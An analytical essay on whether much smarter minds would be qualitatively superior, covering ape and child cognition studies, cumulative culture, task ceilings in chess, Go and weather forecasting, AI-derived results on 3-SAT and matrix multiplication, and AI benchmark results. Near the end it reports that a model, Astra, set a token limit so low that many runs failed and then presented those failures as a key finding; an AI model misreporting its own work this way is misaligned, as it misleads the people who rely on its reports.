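
If human brains are better all round, humans should beat apes at every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the physical and social tasks of their Primate Cognition Test Battery to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and lived in African sanctuaries.

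| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what a person was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

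Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, rather than a generally better mind, and that children use these skills to learn everything else. The team calls this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

The equal physical scores are weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem, because guessing makes differences in ability look smaller. Animals could earn points by guessing on 90% of the physical tasks but on only a third of the social ones. If one animal knows which of two cups holds the food on 36% of trials and another knows on 20%, and both guess the rest of the time, they score 68% and 60%, so a 16-point gap in knowledge becomes an 8-point gap in scores.

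Another reason for doubt is that monkeys did about as well as apes on the battery, as Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*. A macaque's brain is at most a quarter the size of a chimpanzee's, which is proportionally at least as large a difference as the one between chimpanzees and humans. Since scores on the battery hardly reflect that difference, they can't show that a larger brain brings no general advantage.

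A human ran every test, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these tasks had found no sign of this, and that the children were shyer than the apes around new people and objects. But they also mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Dogs have much smaller brains than chimpanzees and a long history of living with people, so success on some of these tasks may depend more on familiarity with humans than on intelligence. Pika and colleagues add that some tasks test only the beginnings of a skill. Following someone's gaze, for example, is much simpler than understanding what that person thinks.

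Age matters too, because Herrmann's team compared toddlers with apes that were mostly much older. *Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) compared 48 children aged two to four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages, and followed 44 young apes for three years. At two, the children and apes did equally well on physical tasks. By four, the children had moved ahead, while the apes performed about as they had at two. The children did better on social tasks from the start, and their lead grew.

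Cannell's measure fits only some of these results. A child of two and a half has a brain nearly three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has had a quarter as long to learn as a ten-year-old chimpanzee. Their totals are fairly close, so the measure predicts about the similar scores on physical tasks that were found. But it also predicts that two-year-old children would be well ahead of two-year-old apes, and they weren't on physical tasks.

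Children's lead over chimpanzees at age four has two plausible explanations. Humans may have a general advantage in learning that takes a few years to show. Or the children may have learned about space, number and cause from two more years of talking with adults, as the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts. Distinguishing these explanations would require raising a child without other people, which would be unethical.

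### Knowledge that builds up

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes biological anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from culture, the sharing of information within communities and across generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2024) also credits this sharing, rather than raw computational capacity, for vaccines and air travel.

The important process is cumulative culture, in which people add to what they inherit. Chimpanzees learn some techniques from one another, such as ways of using a stick, but rarely improve on them. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the analogy, gives some of Henrich's examples. Most people can learn to calculate with Arabic numerals, though very few could have invented them. European explorers died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know the local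 techniques. Some societies that became small and isolated lost the ability to make boats and other complex tools.

A simple model shows how much depends on passing knowledge on. Suppose each generation discovers an amount $a$ for itself and passes on a share $r$ of everything the previous generation knew:

$$K_{t+1} = rK_t + a, \qquad K_{\text{final}} = \frac{a}{1-r}$$

If half of a population's stock of knowledge, $K$, survives each handover between generations, $K$ levels off at two generations' worth of discoveries. If 90% survives, it levels off at ten, and if 99% survives, at a hundred. The individuals are equally inventive in every case. A fairly small improvement in copying can therefore greatly increase what a population knows, and a population that becomes worse at copying will lose techniques it already had.

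The timing of human history fits this account. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. For well over 90% of that time, people with brains like ours lived without either. The steepest rise in human power came without any growth in the brain. A participant in the discussion quotes the writer David Chapman making this point, though Chapman exaggerates when he says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Those humans cooked, made complex tools and spread across most of the world before anyone farmed.

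The discussion opens with a related doubt about whether intelligence brings control. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, but leopards still kill them. Smarter animal species don't regularly wipe out or dominate others. Humans are the one clear exception, and a single case can't establish how power grows with intelligence.

### What culture needed from the brain

One participant in the discussion goes further and claims, implausibly, that an individual human and an individual chimpanzee are about equally intelligent. Humans also started with no accumulated knowledge, and the ancestors of today's chimpanzees have had just as long to build some up. Luck does not seem to explain the difference either, because people in several parts of the world began farming independently. Researchers have also tried giving human culture to chimpanzees. In the 1960s they brought up a chimpanzee named Washoe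 much like a child, and she learned about 130 signs by her trainers' count, but no ape has come close to a four-year-old's command of language.

So something about the human brain made cumulative culture possible. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that it was a general increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between its parts. They link this increase to the number of neurons in the cortex. In their theory, humans have no special module for language or for understanding other minds, only more of the capacity that other primates already had.

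The theory has to explain how a difference in degree could produce abilities that other primates seem to lack entirely. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Uniquely Human Cognition* illustrates this with the pattern ABAB. Recognising it requires remembering at least four items, so an animal that can remember only three will never see the pattern but would see it easily if it could remember one more.

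Copying seems to work in a similar way. In an experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one or two stages of a puzzle box's solution by watching others. Only the children, who were three and four years old, managed the three-stage solution. Most useful techniques, from making a stone axe to preparing a poisonous root, take more than two steps. A species that loses track after the second step will keep reinventing simple techniques and never accumulate complex ones. In terms of the simple model, a modest gain in capacity could have moved $r$ from near zero to near one.

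This is the best reply to the claim that culture explains everything, but it doesn't fit all of the evidence. The apes in Herrmann's study may have lacked a specifically social skill, because they copied only about one demonstration in ten even though the problems were fairly simple. Researchers also disagree about the memory difference. Vinding writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, whereas Cantlon and Piantadosi list memory for objects, sets and sequences among the things humans do better. In their 2021 review, *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, Laland and Seed called human cognitive uniqueness "poorly understood".

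The most likely account combines the two explanations. Some change in the brain, in size, wiring or both, allowed people to copy one another reliably. Culture then produced most of the visible difference between humans and chimpanzees, and also made larger brains more useful. If so, the usual comparison exaggerates the effect of extra brain tissue. People compare a chimpanzee with an engineer who has inherited thousands of years of discoveries, and attribute the whole difference to a brain three or four times as large. A fairer comparison would use a human who lived before there was much to inherit.

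### Whether it can happen again

Even if a modest change in the brain produced the gap between chimpanzees and humans, the next change won't necessarily do as much. Vinding argues that humans took two steps from zero to one that nobody can repeat. They acquired symbolic language, which made abstract knowledge possible, and they developed technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have no physics, while human physics already predicts the motion of the planets very accurately, so even a far more intelligent machine could only make those predictions somewhat better. Similarly, humans have already discovered natural selection, so no other species can be the first on Earth to do so.

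Cannell reaches a similar conclusion, although he expects larger artificial brains to gain new skills and knowledge. He sees no reason why size alone should bring another change as fundamental as the shift from learning from a single life to learning from a whole population, and he thinks the main advantage of digital minds will probably be speed.

Vinding is right that some firsts can't recur, but by his own account the leap doesn't look finished. He says that it happened gradually, mostly between early humans and modern ones, and that it has sped up in recent centuries. In the simple model, raising the share of knowledge that survives from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the final stock by ten, just as raising it from 90% to 99% did. Software can make perfect copies of what it has learned, so machines could keep gaining from a step that humans took long ago. Eventually the gains would depend on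 other things, such as the rate of new discoveries and how much one mind can absorb.

Yudkowsky addressed the same objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, several years before Vinding's essay. He accepts that humans may have crossed a threshold when they began to pool their knowledge. But he doubts that such a young species is already 99% of the way past it, and suggests that the figure could be 10% or 0.03%. His main example of a later improvement in communication is the printing press. It seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, which would be odd if most of the benefit came from being able to share knowledge at all. He also points out that each gain, such as the invention of the steam engine, can happen only once, yet new gains have kept coming.

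Yudkowsky lists several abilities that humans lack and machines might have: moving onto more hardware, rewriting their own code, carrying out very long chains of steps without an error, and copying complete skills from one mind to another. Most of these would make a machine faster, more reliable or more numerous. A form of self-rewriting, in which a mind builds new concepts to suit each problem, would most clearly improve the quality of its thinking. Yudkowsky considers this a threshold that humans haven't reached, but nobody has shown that such a mind would understand things that people couldn't.

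There may also be steps that nobody can name. Before language existed, no animal could have described what it was missing, so our failure to imagine the next step is only weak evidence that there isn't one, though it isn't evidence that there is one either. People have theories of computation and of physical limits, so they are better placed than chimpanzees to look for such a step.

### Universal explainers

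The physicist David Deutsch argues that no step beyond humans would compare to the one from chimpanzees to humans. He holds that humans, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. A machine might think faster or remember more, but in his view people can make up for that with time, notes and computers.

Computers have a similar property, in that even a simple one can run any program a more powerful one can, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky discusses a fictional version of Deutsch's idea, the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, which holds that a mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. He suspects that computing inspired the theorem, but he thinks the comparison fails. If immortal and never bored, someone who can't understand linear algebra could use an endless strip of paper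 to calculate, step by step, everything that happens in the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann. The calculation would produce correct linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't understand it. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse could do the same calculation.

That removes one argument for Deutsch's view without refuting it, since his claim is about understanding, not following rules. Yudkowsky's other evidence is that many people have tried to learn linear algebra and failed, and that some probably never could. Deutsch could answer that they lacked good teaching, enough time or enough interest. The question remains open because nobody has tested whether these people could learn it with a patient tutor and more time than a human lifetime allows.

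Memory is a harder problem for him. An animal that can hold only three items in mind won't see the pattern in ABAB however long it looks, and there may be patterns that need more than a human mind can hold. Writing things down helps a great deal. Someone with a three-item memory could put the letters on paper and compare them two at a time. But they would need to guess which things were worth writing down and comparing, which is trivial with four letters but might be most of the difficulty with a million interacting parts. People usually cope by grouping parts under a new concept, which works only if the subject can be simplified that way.

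Even if Deutsch is right in principle, people might need an impractically long time to understand some things. Suppose that a full explanation of some disease ran to 100 billion words and nobody could shorten it. Reading it at 250 words a minute, without sleeping, would take about 760 years. A machine that could read it in a day and remember all of it would have an advantage only in speed and memory, because people with unlimited time could reach the same insights. But a doctor who has to treat a patient this year doesn't have unlimited time. Deutsch's view, if correct, rules out minds that are superior in quality in the strict sense, but machines could still far outperform people at any work with a deadline.

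Vinding quotes a more modest claim from the economist Robin Hanson, who was replying to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people are capable of it and already have sciences of mind that apply to many possible minds, including much more capable ones. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who takes the extreme case of a computer built around a star. People can already calculate how much computing it could do and how long its messages to other stars would take.

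Hanson is probably right about the general nature of such minds, but understanding that nature doesn't put people on equal terms with them. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew how it worked and could predict that it would win, but they couldn't predict its moves. As Yudkowsky notes, anyone who could predict them all would have been at least as good at chess as Deep Blue.

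### What evidence could settle

More experiments could resolve much of the disagreement about brains and culture. Researchers could have animals watch a member of their own species demonstrate techniques with different numbers of steps, and test how many steps each species can copy. If apes copy short sequences well and fail only at longer ones, limited capacity is the better explanation. If they fail even at a single step, a missing social skill is more likely. The puzzle-box experiment supports the capacity explanation and Herrmann's results support the social-skill explanation, but the two used different tasks and demonstrators.

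Artificial networks are a better test of scale than the comparison between chimpanzees and humans, because developers can enlarge a network while keeping its design and training text the same. Huang and colleagues found that only their larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex, which is a small example of added scale producing a new skill. However, people had designed those tasks and could do them themselves. To support the conclusion of the chimpanzee argument, a model would have to gain, from scale alone, an ability that people don't have.

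A machine that took another step comparable to language would prove that such a step exists, but decades of larger machines without one would only make it less likely. Deutsch's claim is hard to test for a different reason. A single truth that people could never understand would refute it, but nobody could wait long enough to be sure that they never would. The nearest thing to a refutation would be a theory that machines used successfully for decades while able people with patient machine tutors kept trying to understand it and made no progress.

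## Limits set by the task

Two people who play noughts and crosses without mistakes will always draw, and a superintelligent machine could do no better against either of them. Extra intelligence only helps on tasks where it is possible to do better than the best humans. For some tasks people can estimate how much improvement is possible, and for a few they can prove it.

### Chess

Chess must have a ceiling too, because it has a finite number of positions and so a best move in each. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect machine would have a rating of around 3,600, some 700 points higher. By the Elo formula, a player 700 points behind can expect a score of

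$$\frac{1}{1+10^{700/400}} \approx 0.017$$

or 1.7 points from 100 games. A draw counts as half a point, so Carlsen at his peak might get three or four draws and lose the rest.

Vinding compares the estimated gap between Carlsen and perfect play in chess with the differences between people. An early beginner has a rating of about 300, about 2,600 points below Carlsen, which is more than three times that gap. Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line with everyone from the village idiot to Einstein close together and a vast space to the right, which suggests the opposite. Vinding concludes that the human range is wider than people assume, but concedes that chess doesn't represent all abilities.

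At least one engine has since been rated above 3,600, the estimate for perfect play. The best engine had reached 3,558 by July 2020, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, and *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives Stockfish a rating of 3,700. No program can play better than perfectly, so either the estimate was too low or the rating scales don't match. A mismatch is quite possible, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines and people earn theirs against people. Grace knows of no particular upper bound on ratings, but Friedel, in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, expects that none will ever get much beyond 4,000.

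Draws are the main reason to expect a ceiling on ratings. A perfect player that won 10% of its games against Stockfish and drew the rest would score 55%, which would put it only 35 points ahead, at 3,735. If it won half the games and drew half, it would be 191 points ahead. The ceiling therefore depends on how often the best engines make a losing mistake, which nobody knows. But Vinding's comparison doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even a ceiling of 4,000 would be only about 1,120 points above Carlsen, less than half the distance from beginner to Carlsen.

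The range above human play is small in Elo points, but it may be as large as the human range when measured by the compute needed to cross it. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes how to measure the gain from doubling compute. An older version of Stockfish plays a match against itself, with 90 seconds for 40 moves on one side and 45 seconds on the other. Starting from very little compute, a doubling adds about 300 Elo points. In the range where engines usually run, it adds about 70, and after ten or so doublings the gain falls to about 30. Getting from Carlsen's rating to Stockfish's by compute alone would take about 12 doublings at 70 points each, a 3,000-fold increase, or 27 doublings at 30 points each, a 160-million-fold increase. The millionfold increase that took computers from novice to world champion lies between these two figures.

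Handicaps are another way to measure the gap. In November 2020 the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest grandmasters, after starting two pawns down. But the essay on Stockfish argues that Stockfish wins even though it does not understand every position better than every human.

Chess may be a poor guide to other work. Its rules are fixed, both players see everything, and the best possible result is a win, which the strongest engines already get in nearly every game against people. Scientists and companies, unlike chess players, can change what is possible by inventing new tools. People have also studied chess for centuries, and players learn within hours whether their play was good enough. In fields where feedback is slow, the best humans could be much further from the best possible performance than they are in chess.

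### Go

The room for improvement above top human play differs even between closed board games. In March 2016 a version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one. DeepMind later rated that version at 3,739. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, was rated 5,185 and won all 100 games of a match between them. The 1,446-point gap means that the older program could expect to win about one game in 4,100. So a Go program already stronger than a top professional had at least twice as much room for improvement as Vinding's estimate leaves above Carlsen in chess.

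Go has almost no draws, because White gets a fractional bonus for moving second, so the ratings of strong players don't bunch up as they do in chess. A game is also longer, with more chances for small mistakes to add up. (The two games' ratings have different zero points, so only the gaps are comparable. Ratings from matches between related programs may also exaggerate the gaps.)

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from search. Its neural network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose each move without looking ahead, and searching ahead added 2,130 points. Nobody knows how much higher perfect play would rate.

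### Forecasting the weather

A weather forecaster faces a limit that has nothing to do with an opponent. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical states soon become very different. Small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If the initial error is $\varepsilon$, the error that makes a forecast useless is $\Delta$, and errors grow at rate $\lambda$, the forecast stays useful for a time

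$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose errors double every two days and start at one thirty-second of the useless level. Five doublings use up the margin, so the forecast lasts ten days. The benefit of better measurements is then a fixed number of days for each tenfold gain:

| Precision of the starting measurements | Useful forecast |
|---|---|
| Present | 10 days |
| 10 times better | 16.6 days |
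| 100 times better | 23.3 days |
| 1,000 times better | 29.9 days |

Forecasts of the real atmosphere probably improve less than in the example. Errors in small features such as thunderclouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to them. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this could limit forecasts to roughly two weeks, however good the measurements. If each tenfold gain in the example added half as many days as the one before, all future gains together would add only 13 days.

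AI has improved weather forecasts within this window. In December 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model had beaten the leading European system on 97% of 1,320 measures, for forecasts up to 15 days ahead. In November 2025, the company said its WeatherNext 2 model beat its previous model on 99.9% of combinations of variable and forecast length, over the same range. These models learn from decades of past weather, so they can make better use of the same observations.

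The two-week limit may be too pessimistic. In 2025 the atmospheric scientists Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used an AI weather model to work out what changes to the starting conditions would have given the best forecasts. With those changes, the model's forecasts had some skill for more than 30 days. But they found the changes by using data on the weather that followed, which a forecaster wouldn't have. Some of the changes also made up for flaws in the model, since they helped a second model much less. The experiment weakens the case for a two-week limit but doesn't show how to forecast beyond it.

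Thinking harder can't replace a missing measurement, however far ahead the limit of weather forecasting lies. A more intelligent forecaster could design better instruments or make plans that work in any weather, but would still need measurements ten times as precise to extend the forecast by a few days.

### A limit that fell

Computer scientists rely on many limits that nobody has proved. One of the most widely used is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Problems in scheduling and chip design can take this form.

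With 300 switches there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Clever algorithms had cut the work to about $1.307^n$ steps for $n$ switches, or $10^{35}$ for 300, but each extra switch still added about 31% to the work. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a better algorithm might reduce that percentage, but none could bring it down towards zero as the puzzles grew.

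On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated algorithm that does exactly this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the main part of the running time:

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n\,/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The $O$ hides a constant factor in the exponent. Because $\sqrt{\log n}$ grows faster than $\log\log n$, the exponent per switch shrinks towards zero as $n$ increases, and ETH is false.

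The square root comes from repeating one step. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains that Anthropic's method turns the puzzle into a sum over a network of $K$ nodes, in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. The algorithm rewrites the condition that two nodes agree on their shared string as a combination of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the rewriting on the merged network. Each extra level of merging squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle, which doubles $\log K$, and multiplies the exponent per bit by a constant less than 1. If that constant is $1/\sqrt{2}$, the exponent falls as $1/\sqrt{\log K}$.

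This improvement is far too slow to be useful. Even if the hidden constant were 1 (with logarithms to base 2), the new formula would beat $1.307^n$ only beyond about $2^{560}$ switches, far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the universe. The actual constants raise the threshold much further. Majdoddin improved Anthropic's method and still estimated that it would overtake the best older algorithms only at about $2^{8.6\text{ billion}}$ switches. For the easiest version he considered, with as many rules as switches, the figure was $2^{420}$ rules. He also proved that a broad class of similar algorithms could not overtake the older ones on general puzzles below roughly $2^{6000}$ switches, so improving the constants won't help much.

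The news alarmed researchers who had built on ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. But many of the results that depended on ETH survive, with almost the same exponents, under a hypothesis from 1990 that Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) returned to in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. It amounts to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^c}$ steps for any fixed $c$ below 1, and the new algorithms are not close to refuting it. For example, ETH implied that finding a route through every point of a flat network takes roughly $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. The older hypothesis still rules out doing it in $2^{n^{0.49}}$.

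Other hard problems remain slow to solve. Fortnow notes that the best algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of $n$ cities, still takes roughly $2^n$ steps, because translating it into 3-SAT creates too many true-or-false variables. No one knows whether P equals NP, that is, whether such problems have truly fast solutions.

ETH was always a conjecture, supported mainly by people's failure to find faster algorithms. Ryan Williams of MIT, a prominent sceptic, told AFP that he felt vindicated (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). The 1990 hypothesis rests on the same kind of evidence, so it could be refuted too.

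### A limit that no intelligence can beat

The amount of computing a task seems to require can fall when someone finds a better method, unless a minimum has been proved. Matrix multiplication, the operation on grids of numbers that takes up most of a neural network's computing time, is a clear example. The textbook method needs $n^3$ multiplications for two grids with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, so two 2-by-2 grids take eight. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) recounts that Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that eight was the minimum and instead found a way to do it with seven.

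To multiply two large grids, Strassen's method splits each into four blocks and multiplies the blocks with seven smaller multiplications instead of eight. It does each smaller multiplication the same way, so the saving compounds. For grids of 1,024 rows, which take ten rounds of splitting, the textbook method needs $8^{10}$ multiplications, about 1.07 billion, and Strassen's needs $7^{10}$, about 282 million. For grids of $n$ rows, the work grows as $n^{\log_2 7}$, or about $n^{2.81}$. The method uses extra additions, but they don't change the exponent.

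Researchers spent the next half-century lowering the exponent. The product has $n^2$ entries, so the exponent can't be below 2, and Alman and Li (2026) note that this was the only known lower bound and that many people conjectured 2 to be the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI brought the exponent down to 9/4. Here is what each exponent gives for grids with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, which are enormous for the later methods:

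| | Exponent | $n^{\text{exponent}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Record before October 2026 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Number of entries in the answer | 2 | 100 million |

On 24 November OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent for matrix multiplication cannot be lower than 9/4. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that any exact method needs at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that minimum is 500 million.

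One example is enough to show that a fast algorithm exists, but proving a lower bound means ruling out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of. The proof that matrix multiplication needs an exponent of at least 9/4, which Kasanmascheff outlines in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, relies on another task, checking whether lists contain repeated items. A network can find repeats by sorting a list and comparing neighbours. If matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4, the identities that made this possible would also compress many such networks into one. The combined network would be smaller than the minimum size set by an earlier theorem, so no such method exists. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more surprised that any lower bound above 2 had been proved than by the value 9/4.

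Even a mind far more capable than any human would still need those 500 million operations if it treated the entries as unknowns, combined them by ordinary arithmetic and gave exact answers for every pair of grids. The theorem doesn't rule out a shortcut for grids that are mostly zeros, an approximate answer or a faster chip. Methods for small grids can also have room for improvement. Using Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4-by-4 grids with 49 multiplications, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers.

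Most experts overestimated the room for improvement in matrix multiplication, and many underestimated it in 3-SAT. Without a proof, an opinion about where a task's limit lies is weak evidence, whether it favours machines or people.

### Whether people can follow

These results also bear on whether machines now reason in ways people can't understand. Within two days of OpenAI announcing its 3-SAT result, Fortnow could point readers to shorter proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had aimed for simplicity instead of the best running time. It is hard to simplify an argument without understanding why it works, which suggests that they understood this one.

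Researchers built on October's matrix result in less than two months. OpenAI had proved that the exponent was at most 9/4, but only for complex numbers and without constructing the algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave an explicit algorithm with an elementary proof. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, replaced one of the proof's main tools and extended the result to every number system in which division works. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) extended it to whole numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) showed, before OpenAI's November proof, that the same ingredients could never give an exponent below 9/4.

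Neither the 3-SAT algorithm nor the faster matrix method is a candidate for qualitative superiority under this test. If specialists can learn an idea in days and improve on it in weeks, other specialists could presumably have found it with enough time. That inference is not certain, since following an argument is easier than inventing it, but the machines' advantage here looks like speed and persistence.

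However, Majdoddin, whose follow-up paper appeared four days after the announcement, states that Claude models searched the literature, developed the proofs and drafted the text under his direction. It isn't clear how much the others used AI. Quick follow-up work may therefore show what people can understand with an AI tutor, which is still human understanding, but it is weaker evidence of what they could have done alone.

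The machines' own explanations were poor. Gasarch (2026) writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that most or all of the papers OpenAI released in early October were hard to read, even for experts. Impagliazzo says in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) that the first version of the ETH proof he received was completely unreadable, so he and his colleagues prepared a clearer one before the release. A working group plans to produce a version that people can read in full. Editing can fix bad writing, which is a different obstacle from an idea too deep to grasp.

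Impagliazzo's larger regret, in the AFP interview, is the loss of the thinking that people share when they solve a problem, which he thinks is often worth more than the answer. He fears that AI will do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, then eventually take over that work too. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had raised a similar concern in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. If they are right, a machine can be far ahead at solving problems while adding little to what anyone understands, and much of the mathematical value of the October papers came from their rewrites.

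On 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Alpöge considers it far too long for any human to check. Reading it at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years. Lean's developers ran the proof through their checker and declared full confidence in it.

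Length alone doesn't make the proof too hard for people to understand, because a team could divide up the reading, and Lean code spells out steps that a mathematician would skip. Alpöge also seems to understand the strategy. In a letter in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes steering Claude towards the right setting by analogy with a simpler problem, after which Claude far outpaced him. He expects other mathematicians to simplify the argument massively. By early December they had had only two weeks to try, so a failure to simplify it by then wouldn't mean much.

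Even if nobody ever managed to shorten a computer's proof, the proof could reflect a long search as easily as a better mind. A result can baffle people because it has no simple explanation. For example, computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and in some of these the quickest win takes more than 500 moves. Grandmasters can check that each move is legal but can't see a plan in most of them. The computers found the moves by working backwards from every checkmate, and nobody credits them with deep insight for that.

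## Abilities that lag behind

In September 2026, the model GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to write out the Navier–Stokes proof in a form that a computer could check. Yet on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of human-style vision, neither Astra nor any rival answered more than half of the visual reasoning questions correctly. People do these tasks well, so gaps like this don't come from a limit on how well the tasks can be done. It is less clear whether more compute will close them.

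### Questions that people find easy

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models, each at its highest effort setting, on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the problems and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds. Three people averaged 96.1%. The models date from mid-2026 or earlier, but they did poorly despite having plenty of inference compute. One likely reason is that a chain of thought consists of words and relies on what the network has already picked out of the image, so longer reasoning would not correct a model that sees six chairs where there are seven.

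Running several models and taking a vote is unlikely to help much either, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the models share. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models by cause. Errors in perception accounted for 53%, failures to infer something the picture only implied for 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning, the skill that mathematics depends on most, for 5%. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause.

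Models improve more at some abilities than at others. Astra ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities that *HumanSightBench* measures, but Qwen-3.8-Max beat it at perceiving colour. Before the researchers added Astra, eight models had all failed the same 62% of the counting questions in all three runs.

People also do poorly on some visual questions. *FlowBench* (2026) asked people and models where objects in a scene were, sometimes after something had moved. On questions about whether objects lay within a certain distance, people were right 71% of the time and Astra 86%. When movement had changed the order of objects in depth, people scored 54%, and every wrong answer they gave had been correct before the movement. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough, but people are clearly not better at vision as a whole.

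### Work graded by the people who do it

Most benchmarks use only questions that software can mark, which leaves out much of what people do at work. Staff at Epoch AI instead gave models tasks from the staff's own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and a single attempt without help.

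*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements in the graders' rubric, which listed what they would expect of a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The paper stresses that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

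Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The average therefore leaves out a success, and a test that keeps dropping solved tasks will understate what models can do.

Six newer models took the test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), though those two had very different results. The October index scores below come from Mantell and Stewart, and Fable 5.2's score comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

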